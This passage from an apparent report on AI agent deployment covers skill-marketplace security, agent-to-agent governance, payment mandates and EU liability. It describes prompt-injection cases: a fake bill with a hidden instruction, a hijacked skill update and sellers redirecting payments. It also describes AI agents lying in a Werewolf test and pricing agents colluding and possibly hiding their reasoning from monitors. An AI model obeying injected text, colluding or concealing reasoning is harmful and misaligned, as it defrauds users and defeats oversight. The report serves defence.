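| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Skills with at least one critical issue in an automated scan | 534 of 3,984 (13.4%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Skills that a person confirmed as malicious | 76 of 3,984 (1.9%) |
| OpenClaw | Skills that ClawScan rated suspicious | 25,504 of 67,453 (37.8%) |
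| OpenClaw | Skills that ClawScan rated malicious | 206 of 67,453 (0.3%) |

Much of the variation comes from differences in definition. The 13.4% includes any skill with a suspicious download, whether or not its author meant harm. The 1.9% is a minimum, because Snyk's researchers didn't have time to check every flagged skill by hand. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a lower figure from an earlier study, which confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 by observing their behaviour. That study ran only the 4,287 skills that had already looked suspicious, so it would have missed malicious skills that looked harmless.

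Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also included skills that ClawHub had since removed, while OpenClaw's figures cover only skills still public on May 31. A store that deletes malicious skills will look cleaner in a later count, even if just as many people keep uploading them.

Scanners also look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on all 67,453 skills: VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a program that searches for dangerous patterns. Only 468 skills were flagged by all three, and 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one. VirusTotal, which mainly searches files for malware, flagged 73% of the skills that ClawScan rated malicious. SkillSpector flagged only 7% of those, but 75% of the skills that ClawScan rated suspicious.

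This is a good argument for using several scanners, but it can't show which one is right. ClawScan's verdicts are automated, and it receives the scanners' results before giving a verdict, so its agreement with any scanner is not fully independent. The researchers also work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, which make two of the three scanners they compared.

Holzbauer and colleagues found similar disagreement on Skills.sh. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

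They then tested whether flagged skills looked less suspicious in context. For example, a script that searches for passwords is alarming by itself but normal in a project that helps companies find leaked passwords. They randomly sampled skills that both of their own scanners had rated as serious risks, and had a language model compare 2,887 of them with their GitHub projects. Only 15, or 0.52%, were in projects that still looked malicious.

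The 0.52% figure is a share of flagged skills, so it is not the malicious share of all skills. It also excludes ClawHub, where skills have no surrounding GitHub project to examine. The model read only short extracts from each project and judged the project more than the skill, so a harmful skill added to a copy of a respectable project might well have passed. Two human reviewers agreed that all 18 projects they checked were benign, but a sample that small can't rule out a malicious share as high as 15%.

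The study gives good reason to doubt that nearly half of ClawHub's skills are malicious. But the overall rate matters less to an installer than whether the particular skill they choose is malicious. Even if only 0.3% of skills were malicious, a firm that installed 20 at random would have about a 6% chance of getting at least one malicious skill.

### MCP servers with unknown owners

A scanner can read a skill's files, but many MCP servers run on their publishers' machines, where neither the store nor the person installing the server can see the code. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company Ox Security reported in autumn 2026 that 67% of the MCP servers in its data ran this way. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of packages on npm, the main public store for JavaScript code.

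Ox examined 542,207 software components between July and October. Among the agent skills it flagged, 44% contained instructions to send data out, and none ran code during installation. Ox also reports that 82%, presumably of the malicious MCP servers only, were malicious in the first version it observed. Comparing a new version with an older one can't reveal an attack that was there from the start.

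Old addresses are another weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that in a separate audit of 15,465 MCP servers, Ox found that more than 2% of the internet addresses they used no longer worked and some were for sale. Someone who bought one of these addresses could impersonate the server that used to be there, and agents still set to use that server might connect.

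Many of these figures come from security companies that sell products to address the problem. Koi's report ends by promoting its own scanner, Snyk's recommends Snyk's tool, and Unit 42's lists Palo Alto Networks' products. The companies therefore have a reason to count generously and emphasise the worst cases. Their findings about specific skills are more reliable than their percentages, because others can check a named skill and OpenClaw removed the ones Unit 42 reported.

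### Verifying the publisher

The first control is to know who is publishing, since two accounts can upload hundreds of malicious skills. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory require publishers to log in through GitHub, according to Holzbauer and colleagues, but anyone can open a GitHub account under an invented name. When Holzbauer and colleagues studied Skills.sh, it had no login for publishers and automatically added skills when people downloaded them with its software.

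Publisher names also need protection. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) discusses scope squatting, in which someone registers a publisher name that users associate with somebody else. Under OpenClaw's process for disputed names, ClawHub staff review evidence and can transfer or hide a name. Checking well-known names before anyone can publish under them would be safer.

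A stranger can also sometimes take over a skill after it is listed. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly link to files on GitHub, and if an owner renames their account, someone else can sometimes claim the old name and replace the files. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that were vulnerable to this, including one with 2,032 downloads. They reserved the account names to protect users and advised the stores to host the files themselves, as ClawHub does.

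### Permissions that the agent enforces

The second control is a list of permitted actions that the installer's agent enforces. Skills have an optional field for listing tools, but in at least one major agent, this field removes the approval prompts for the listed tools and leaves all other tools available.

Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills listed anything in this field, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. On ClawHub the share was 88%. Older research on phone apps and browser extensions found the opposite, that developers asked for more permissions than they needed. The difference makes sense because an app stops working if it lacks a permission, while a skill works just as well with an incomplete list. If agents start enforcing the lists, publishers will probably begin to ask for too much, and stores will have to check for that instead.

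Enforcement is easiest for code, because the installer can run a skill's scripts in a container that reaches only the listed folders and internet addresses. A skill's written instructions are harder to restrict. Once they are in the model's context, the harness can't determine whether a payment request came from the user or from the skill. To avoid this problem, the invoice assistant could run each outside skill in a separate session without the payment tool and pass only the result back to the main session.

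Permissions should also be narrow. In one of Ox's tests, a user gave an MCP server permanent permission to read a harmless file, and the server then read a file of secrets without another prompt. Anthropic, whose programming agent Ox used, replied that the permission worked as documented. A permission limited to the harmless file would have prevented the second read.

### Review before publication

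According to OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk Insights for Security Leaders*, nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious test server without review, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

Holzbauer and colleagues paid about one US cent or less per skill for an automated comparison of the skill with its project. Human review is far more expensive. At ten minutes each, the 25,504 skills that ClawScan rated suspicious would take about 4,250 hours to review, or more than two years for one full-time reviewer. A store therefore has to choose which skills people review, and it makes sense to start with those that can spend money, reach credentials or send messages.

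Even careful review will miss some attacks. Pandey and colleagues read 140 randomly chosen skills that their system had rated benign and found no threats. They calculated that up to about 2.1% of the skills rated benign could still be malicious, which would be more than 800 in a store with 40,000 such skills.

### Signed versions and new reviews

A digital signature lets the installer's agent check who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. It doesn't show that the file is safe, because a malicious publisher can sign malware too. Koc and colleagues describe signing as a step that the ClawHub store had planned but not yet implemented. OpenClaw can already check the fingerprints of some downloaded plugins.

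The agent has to do this check properly. *Plugin4Shell*, from the security company AIR, describes a flaw in four major coding agents that let an attacker replace a trusted plugin even when users had pinned it to an exact version. AIR points out that no marketplace could fix the flaw, so users had to update their agents.

Every update also needs a new review, because safe past releases are weak evidence that the next one is safe. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes three malicious releases of a memory plugin for OpenClaw. They came from an account that had released genuine versions earlier, and the security company Socket suspected that someone had taken over the account. The releases bypassed the project's normal build process, and a store could have treated that as a warning sign.

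An update that needs new permissions should wait until the installer agrees. For other updates, the store can compare the old and new versions, including the instructions, and hold any that change where data or money goes. It can't compare versions of an MCP server that runs on the publisher's own machine. The installer can only limit what that server receives, for instance by sending it an invoice total instead of the whole invoice.

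### Recalls and activity records

Removing a listing leaves installed copies running, so a recall depends on agents checking for it. The store can publish a signed list of dangerous versions, which each agent downloads every hour and compares with what it has installed. This protects users' privacy because the store needs no record of who installed what.

Stopping the software may not be enough. According to Unit 42, some early ClawHub malware set up a scheduled task that kept running after the user removed the skill. After the MemTensor attack, Socket advised users to delete leftover files, end the malware's processes and replace every secret the plugin could have reached. A recall notice should include instructions like these.

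Activity records help installers find out what to repair. Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, imagines a finance team that installs an extension to reconcile invoices. A week later, a supplier reports that the system has forwarded a confidential attachment, and nobody can tell which extension ran or what else it sent. The invoice assistant's harness should therefore record each tool call with the time, the recipient or account, and the name and version of every loaded skill. If three skills were loaded, the record narrows the search to those three, though it won't prove which one was responsible.

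### How ClawHub compares with Bouzoukas's minimum duties

Bouzoukas, a technologist who works on platform governance, proposes six duties for any marketplace whose extensions can act for users. The table compares these duties with ClawHub's written rules, which appear in its own *Security Audits* and *Moderation and Account Safety* and in OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*.

| Proposed duty | ClawHub's rules and practice | Met? |
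|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher signature | Listings show the owner, source and version, but signing was still only a plan in mid-2026 | Partly |
| Clear disclosure of access, with minimal permissions by default | Publishers should declare what a skill needs, and audits look for mismatches, but a skill can still use the agent's other permissions | Partly |
| Restricted defaults for risky actions | The audits warn users about risky abilities but don't restrict them | No |
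| Activity records that users can see | Listings show scan results and version information, not what a skill did after installation | No |
| A kill switch that stops the extension | ClawHub can hide or revoke a listing, but the rules contain no procedure for stopping installed copies | Only for new installations |
| Removal deadlines and notice to affected users | The rules contain no deadline for removal and no promise to notify installers | No |

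ClawHub does fairly well on the duties it can carry out on its own website. It also lets publishers appeal. Bouzoukas doesn't include appeals, but they matter because scanners flag so many legitimate skills. Most of ClawHub's gaps come after installation, when the store and the agent have to work together. OpenClaw makes both, so it is better placed than most to close those gaps.

Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory had larger gaps on the first duty when Holzbauer and colleagues studied them in early 2026. Both could send users to files whose owner had changed. Their download tools fetched skills from GitHub, so removing a listing didn't remove the files. SkillsDirectory did moderate submissions and scan them with more than 50 rules, and Skills.sh displayed results from three outside scanners.

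The duties are a sensible minimum, but two of them need care. Bouzoukas wants marketplaces to be able to show from their own records what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped. For an agent on a firm's own computer, this could mean sending the marketplace a log of the firm's mail and payments. The marketplace could keep the version and recall history, while whoever installed the agent keeps the activity log and shares the relevant part in a dispute.

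A kill switch also gives the store power over other people's machines. Someone who hacked the store could disable thousands of agents at once, or a mistaken recall could stop firms from paying wages. Requiring two people to approve a recall and letting people who installed the agent override it after a clear warning would both help.

Bouzoukas also asks stores to publish the share of extensions with verified publishers and clear disclosures, and the time it takes to disable a harmful extension. If every ClawHub skill had a permission list, the store would report full coverage of disclosures even if most of the lists were wrong. An independent reviewer should test a sample of the lists against what the skills do.

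### Listing, updating and recalling the invoice assistant

Suppose the developer lists version 1.0 of the invoice assistant in a store that has all these controls. The store confirms the developer's company registration. The permission list allows the assistant only to read one mailbox, email known suppliers, pay accounts that the user has confirmed, and contact the model provider.

A scanner flags the assistant because it reads outside email and spends money. A reviewer confirms that it is powerful but finds that its abilities match its purpose, and approves it with a high risk level. The store signs the package, and 2,000 firms install it over the next few months. The €500 approval limit is on by default in every copy.

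Then an attacker steals the developer's login and releases version 1.1. The only visible change is a new instruction to send a copy of each invoice to an "archive service". The store's automated review passes the update because many firms archive their invoices. Copies of the agent with automatic updates begin installing it at a rate of 50 an hour.

Some firms have fixed their copy at version 1.0 and are unaffected. In others, the harness enforces the permission list and blocks the unfamiliar address. But some firms let the assistant email anyone because they often deal with new suppliers, and these firms' invoices reach the attacker.

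One firm notices the blocked connections and reports them six hours after the release. The store takes two more hours to confirm the problem, by which time 400 copies have the bad version. If the store had offered the update to only 40 copies on the first day, the bad version would have reached no more than 40 firms. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route, with a person reviewing them before release.

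1. The store freezes the developer's account, so that the attacker can't release another version, and blocks downloads of 1.1.
2. It adds 1.1 to the list of dangerous versions. Within an hour, the agents that check the list stop 1.1 and return to 1.0, so firms can still pay their bills.
3. Suppose 40 of the 400 copies are offline or don't check the list. The store contacts those firms through the details they gave when they bought the assistant.
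4. All 400 firms use their activity records to find out which invoices went to the attacker. They replace the assistant's mail and bank credentials, tell the affected suppliers and compare recent payments with their bank statements.
5. They also check every supplier note the assistant wrote while running 1.1. A false account number would still be there after the return to 1.0.
6. The developer proves their identity again, secures the account and releases version 1.2. A person reviews the whole package before anyone can install it.

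The developer should rehearse a recall before the first listing. They can install ten test copies, publish a harmless version marked as dangerous, and time how long each copy takes to stop. At least one copy should be offline when the recall begins, to check whether it stops the marked version as soon as it reconnects.

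## When the agent deals with agents owned by others

Suppose a supplier replaces its emailed bills with a billing agent. The invoice assistant now asks that agent about price rises, negotiates discounts for early payment and agrees delivery dates with it. The assistant's operator can't see the other agent's instructions, model or logs. The supplier also wants to be paid more, and sooner, than the operator's firm wants to pay. If something goes wrong, each firm can stop only its own agent, and by then the supplier may have shipped goods or placed orders of its own.

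The other agent's messages are a poor guide to its reliability. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to identify hidden liars. AI agents in the lying role won 70% of the games, whereas each side wins about half the time among competent human players.

### Three tiers of governance

In an August 2026 study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort dealings between agents by the minimum governance that both sides share.

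| Tier | Who governs the agents | What trust rests on | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | Provenance: the organisation knows where each agent came from | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, under rules they agreed or a platform set | Mediation: the common rules and the systems that enforce them | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared framework for what passes between them |
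| Open environments | Nobody governs the whole | Verification where it is possible, and otherwise nothing | Each organisation for its own agents; anything wider takes voluntary cooperation |

An agent's tier depends on where its operator chooses to deploy it, regardless of the agent's capability. Each tier also has the risks of the one before it.

In the third tier, the operator's two main options are to restrict the agent to a narrow task with few tools, or to give it more freedom and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. The second option depends on public systems that hardly exist yet. Also, no institution can halt dealings between agents when a fault spreads from one to the next, as a stock exchange can suspend trading.

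The first option suits the invoice assistant, which could accept only an invoice number, an amount and a due date from outside agents, in a fixed format, and send anything else to a person. The firm would miss some discounts that an agent with more freedom might have negotiated.

### How the tiers fit the four stages

The stages in this report describe who can use an agent, while the tiers describe whom the agent deals with. They often don't match.

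| Stage | Usual tier | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Local | None, while the agent works alone | Dealing with unknown agents online puts it in the open tier |
| Shared | Singular, if one firm runs every agent | Departments or partner firms that run their own agents make it federated |
| Public | Federated, if customers' agents accept the operator's terms | Letting anyone's agent write in without an account makes it open |
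| Marketplace | Federated, for dealings under the store's rules | A copy that contacts agents outside the store is in the open tier |

The largest mismatch is at the local stage. Reid and colleagues list OpenClaw as an example of the open tier because it can check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems without any register of whom to trust. An owner running it on a laptop may therefore face the hardest tier alone. The study also doesn't cover dealings between two personal agents, so its controls are designed for cases with an organisation on at least one side.

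An operator can also change tiers without noticing. A website built for people may already be serving their agents, which don't have to identify themselves. Tests meant to keep software out, such as picture puzzles, increasingly fail to stop capable agents.

### An outdated spending limit

Reid and colleagues give an invented example from the federated tier. A firm authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the firm realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000.

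Inside one firm, a manager could cancel the order. Here another company has a deal and may already be acting on it, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have prevented this by making the agent check its limit again just before committing. The marketplace could also hold each deal for a cooling-off period, though this would slow every honest sale.

### Sellers that stop competing

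Pricing agents can keep prices high without exchanging messages. Suppose two sellers each pay €8 for an item, charge €12 and sell 90 a day, for a daily profit of €360. One cuts its price to €11 and sells 150 on the first day, for a profit of €450. The next day the other matches the cut, and from then on each sells 95 a day for a profit of €285. The first seller earns €90 more on the first day but €75 less on every later day, so by the end of the third day the cut has cost it money. An agent that learns from such results will stop cutting prices, even if nobody told it to collude.

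Something similar may have happened with older software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models, and the evidence for language-model agents comes from simulations.

Sellers profit when their agents collude and have little reason to stop it, so the marketplace has to. It can look for prices that rise together across supposedly independent sellers, and suspend the agents involved. It can also require sellers to monitor their agents' reasoning. But if sellers train agents to avoid suspicious reasoning, the agents may learn to hide it and go on colluding.

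### One owner with many identities

In the open tier, an agent may check a stranger's reputation before trading. If new identities are easy to create, a fraudster can register hundreds of agents that praise one another, which is called a Sybil attack. The reputation system treats each agent's praise as independent, so the fraudster looks like a popular supplier.

Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could link the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people. Owning many agents isn't an attack in itself, but it makes the number of agents recommending someone nearly meaningless.

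The remedy is to tie each agent to a verified owner and count owners rather than agents. Technical standards for this exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues the identities. Until one does, the invoice assistant's operator should ignore recommendations from unknown agents and start with small orders that the firm can afford to lose.

### Testing against agents the operator can't inspect

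An operator without access to the supplier's agent can build substitutes to test against. One could be honest, another could raise the price at the last moment, and a third could claim a delivery that never happened or hide instructions in its messages. Reid and colleagues warn that such tests are only as good as the operator's guesses about other people's agents. In the federated tier, the marketplace can improve on these tests by having its members test their real agents together, using fake money.

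### What happened in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market at Microsoft in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as dishes from a Mexican restaurant, plus one or two features, such as parking. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked questions, received offers and paid.

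They scored each purchase as follows:

Utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40, so a suitable meal bought for $18 scores 40 − 18 = 22. The same meal at a restaurant without the required parking has a fit of 0 and scores −18. The total across all customers measures how well the market served them.

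When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. Most models did worse when they had to search for themselves. The total also fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

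The agents also tended to take the first offer they received. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, although GPT-4.1 chose first offers only 4.5 times as often as third offers when hiring contractors. The ratio doesn't measure what buyers lost, because a buyer who takes the first of several equally good offers loses nothing.

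A business's place in the search results had little effect on the leading models, which suggests that their main problem was paying before other offers arrived.

Some sellers tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections. Almost none of these attempts worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but prompt injections often made GPT-4o and two small open models send every payment to the manipulative seller.

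All these models are now old, and the agents could not learn from earlier purchases. Newer studies cover only part of the question. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, choose between New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, each shown with the hotels in both orders. Five models, all small or weak, picked the first-listed hotel 88–100% of the time. The other 23 weighed price and quality, but their choices differed widely. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

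*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much more a seller can charge by adding a marketing cue, still found that AI shoppers strongly preferred the first option. Kireyev showed all the options at once, so we can't tell from that study whether newer models would wait for a later offer.

An operator can have the harness collect offers until a deadline and then give them to the model together, in random order. This keeps a seller from winning just by being fast, though the firm may miss a discount that expires before the deadline.

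### Paying one invoice with a signed mandate

When an agent pays, the seller and the payment company need to know whose agent it is and what its owner approved. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one way to prove this. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins. Version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while its owner is absent, came out on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*.

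AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. An open mandate sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed mandate covers one specific purchase. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the possible limits, including who may receive money, how much, when and from which card or account. For repeated payments, the user can also set a frequency and a total budget.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is written for online shops, but an agent could pay a supplier's €1,400 bill by following much the same steps.

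1. The owner approves two open mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. They allow one payment of up to €1,500 to this supplier, from the firm's card, before the end of the month. The approval screen must run on ordinary code, because a language model could misstate what the owner is signing.
2. The mandates include the assistant's public key. The assistant signs with a matching private key, so others can check that a request came from this assistant and not another agent.
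3. The supplier sends a signed bill for €1,400.
4. The assistant signs two closed mandates for that exact bill. The one for the supplier covers what the firm is buying, and the one for the payment companies covers the payment. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the bill, so nobody can reuse them for a different one.
5. The company that holds the firm's card details checks the signatures and limits in ordinary code, then releases a payment credential for this bill.
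6. The supplier checks its mandate, and its payment processor checks that the credential matches the bill. Both return signed receipts.

If a prompt injection replaces the supplier with a fraudster, step 5 fails because the fraudster isn't on the list. A payment of €1,900 fails too. But if the supplier's agent talks the assistant into accepting a bill for €1,490, the payment goes through. The mandate limits what the assistant may spend, but the assistant can still make a bad deal within that limit. The owner also has to make sure the supplier on the list is the real one.

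A signed limit can become outdated, as it did for the firm that meant $10,000. AP2 recommends the earliest expiry date that leaves enough time for the task. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another, so if the assistant hires a second agent to pay, the owner needs a separate way to authorise that agent.

Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes a companion system from Mastercard, Verifiable Intent, that lets the card issuer check what the user approved without relying on the agent's own logs. These records can help settle a dispute, but AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss.

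### Whose side the agent is on

A mandate doesn't control which seller an agent chooses within the mandate's limits. If the company that runs the agent also sells products or advertising, it may profit from a choice that is worse for the user.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that agents controlled by platform companies are the likely default, because the companies that dominate search, shopping and communication already have the users, data and money to make their agents popular. Such an agent could favour the company's products or those of paying partners, and users who let it do their research would be less likely to notice. After years of learning a user's habits, the agent would be hard to replace.

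Kapoor and colleagues propose an alternative, an "agent advocate" that the user controls and that acts only for the user. It could run on the user's computer or in an encrypted private cloud. They also want public access to computing power and independent models, open technical standards, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

This argument rests on incentives and includes no measurement of how often agents favour their owners. But the incentive is real, and one ClawHub skill has already sent users to banks and brokers that paid its publisher. Kireyev found that models from the same provider were no more similar in which hotel chains they favoured than models from different providers. This is weak reassurance, because the test didn't involve a platform that sells rooms.

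Like other local agents, an agent advocate on the user's own computer usually runs a smaller model, which is easier to hijack. In Kireyev's test, the models that nearly always chose the first hotel were also small or weak, and a platform could steer such models just by reordering its list. A private cloud can run a better model, but someone has to pay for it and maintain it.

Platforms can also block outside agents or give them worse service, which users can't fix themselves. Even Kapoor and colleagues accept that an advocate would need some service to find sellers. And if a user's own agent is hijacked, there may be no company that can shut it down or help recover any lost money.

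For many small firms, a platform's agent may therefore still be the safer choice, provided they check it for bias. A firm can ask the operator whether any seller pays to be recommended. It can also give the agent the same offers twice, swapping only the sellers' names the second time. If the agent keeps choosing the same name even when that seller's offer is now worse, the firm should choose its suppliers itself and let the agent handle only the paperwork.

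## Who answers for what the agent does

Suppose a freelance electrician did a job last week, and a fraudster emails the invoice assistant a fake €450 bill for it in her name. The bill contains a new account number and a hidden instruction to attach her earlier invoices "for reference". The amount is below the €500 approval limit, so the assistant pays without asking anyone. It also sends the fraudster a year of invoices, which show the electrician's home address and real bank details.

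The fraudster should pay for all of this, but usually nobody can find them, so someone else has to bear the loss. Who that is can change as the agent moves from a laptop to a marketplace.

### Causing, preventing and being liable

People can help cause a harm without being able to prevent it or having to pay for it. The fraudster imitated the electrician's invoices, but she had no control over the assistant. The model provider could have made the attack less likely through training, though it couldn't have known that this account number was false. The developer could have stopped the payment with a tool that only pays confirmed accounts. Whether any of them is liable, meaning a court would make them pay, also depends on contracts and statutes.

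Someone who breaks a contract owes the other party compensation. Failing to take reasonable care can also make a person liable for negligence, even to a stranger. Under strict liability, even a careful manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product. The assistant can't be liable, because it isn't a legal person and has no money of its own.

The firm usually bears the loss first at every stage. Paying a fraudster doesn't normally settle a debt, so the firm still owes the electrician €450, and its bank may not refund the money it lost. Under EU payment law, a bank that sends money to the account number its customer supplied has generally met its obligation, although it must help try to recover the payment. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to offer to check whether the payee's name matches the account number. A firm whose assistant ignores a mismatch has a weak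 claim to a refund, so the harness should stop the payment whenever the bank reports a mismatch.

### The same payment at four stages

The table lists what each party could have done about the €450 payment or the leaked invoices.

| Stage | User | Developer | Operator | Model provider | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Phone the electrician about the new account | The same person: allow payments only to confirmed accounts | The same person: keep old invoices out of the agent's reach | Train the model to resist hidden instructions | Nothing, unless the user installed a skill |
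| Shared | Report the unfamiliar account | Make a second colleague confirm new accounts | Give the agent only the records each task needs | The same | The same |
| Public | Confirm new payees when asked | Block attachments to unknown addresses | Notice one false account number in several customers' bills | Warn operators about new attacks | The same |
| Marketplace | Question unexpected payments | Ship safe defaults and fix known flaws | The buyer: keep those defaults and limit outside skills | The same | Review skills and recall bad ones |

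At the local stage, the owner almost certainly bears the €450 loss, because model providers' terms usually limit their liability and the owner chose to let the assistant pay unconfirmed accounts. If someone misuses the electrician's details, her most obvious claim is also against the owner.

At the shared stage, the firm pays for losses the agent causes. Employers are generally responsible for what their staff do at work, and a firm that lets software act in its name can expect to be treated similarly. The firm is unlikely to recover the money from the colleague who forwarded the bill.

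At the public stage, the customer's firm loses the money first and may try to recover it from the operator. The operator's terms may limit the amount recovered to a few months' fees. The firm's claim is much stronger if the operator knew of the danger, for example because 30 other customers had already reported the same false account number.

At the marketplace stage, the buyer again bears the loss first. If a malicious skill changed the account number, its author is the most to blame but probably the hardest to find. The developer may be liable if they bundled the skill with the assistant or left a known flaw unfixed. The store is less likely to pay, because EU law protects platforms that host other people's material as long as they don't know it is illegal and act quickly once they do.

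These are likely outcomes under ordinary contract and negligence law, and a different contract or country could change any of them.

### When data protection law applies

The leak raises separate questions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so a homeowner whose assistant leaks an electrician's invoices for rewiring their kitchen is probably exempt, but a firm is not, even if it has one employee and runs the assistant on a laptop.

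The exemption is narrow. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that a church volunteer who published details about her colleagues on a website wasn't exempt, because anyone could read them. In *Ryneš* (2014), it held that using a home security camera that also filmed the street wasn't exempt either. The owner of an agent that posts about people online may therefore be subject to the GDPR, even if they run it as a hobby. The exemption also doesn't cover companies that provide the means to process personal data, so the operator of a public service has duties even when all its customers are private individuals.

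Those duties depend on whether a party is a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles the data for a controller. At the public stage, the customer's firm is normally the controller and the operator is its processor. If the operator uses the invoices for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller for that use.

The electrician can claim compensation for financial loss and distress. If the firm and the operator are both responsible for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from either, and they then divide the cost. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored the controller's instructions. The firm must also report the leak to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

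### EU product liability from December 9, 2026

New EU rules on defective products are due to take effect on December 9, 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

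The directive originally covered products marketed after December 9, but a correction changed the date to December 8, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of progress in the member states by the law firm Reed Smith. Older products stay under the previous rules.

Each country has to write the directive into its own law, and many were behind schedule. By Reed Smith's count, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't sue a company under the directive alone, though courts have to interpret existing national law in line with it where possible.

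The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. It would therefore do little about the false bill.

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends €450 to a fraudster | No | It is a purely financial loss |
| The assistant leaks the electrician's address | No | Privacy breaches fall under other laws |
| A home agent deletes someone's only copies of family photos | Yes, if a defect caused it | It destroys data that nobody uses for work |
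| The same agent deletes a firm's accounts | No | The data is for professional use |
| An agent that controls the heating lets a family's pipes freeze and burst | Yes, if a defect caused it | It damages private property |

A manufacturer can't avoid liability for covered harms by warning that the agent may make mistakes or by excluding liability in its terms. If an attacker exploits a weakness that makes the product defective, the manufacturer still owes the full amount. It can usually defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but that would be hard to argue about prompt injection because security researchers have written about it for years.

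Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes the invoice assistant's code is not liable under the directive. If a company builds that code into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the code. Supplying software also counts as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it and the supplier uses that data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

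An online store is liable in the same way as a distributor only if two conditions are met. It must have presented the product so that an average consumer would think the store, or a trader under its control, was supplying it. It must also have failed to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of the injured person's request. A store can therefore avoid most claims under the directive by clearly identifying its publishers, which is a good reason to verify them.

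The directive also covers agents that change after the sale. A manufacturer that can still send updates remains responsible for defects those updates introduce and for harmful behaviour the agent learns. Anyone else who makes a major change outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies the changed product, becomes its manufacturer. The developer's responsibility for an outside skill depends on whether it agreed to the skill's integration. Making it technically possible for users to add a skill doesn't count as agreement, and neither does recommending a brand. If the developer presents the skill as part of the product, both the developer and the skill's author can be liable.

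### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties that regulators enforce with fines, but it doesn't give the electrician a claim for her losses. In 2025 the European Commission dropped its proposal for a separate AI liability directive, so negligence claims still depend on national law.

Under the Act, the provider of an AI system is whoever develops it and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. The invoice assistant's provider is therefore its developer, while the company behind the model has separate duties. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional.

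Someone who uses the assistant only for household bills has no duties as a deployer. If they start using it for their business, they take on those duties, and they may also be its provider because they built it. At the public and marketplace stages, the developer is the provider and the firms that use the assistant are deployers.

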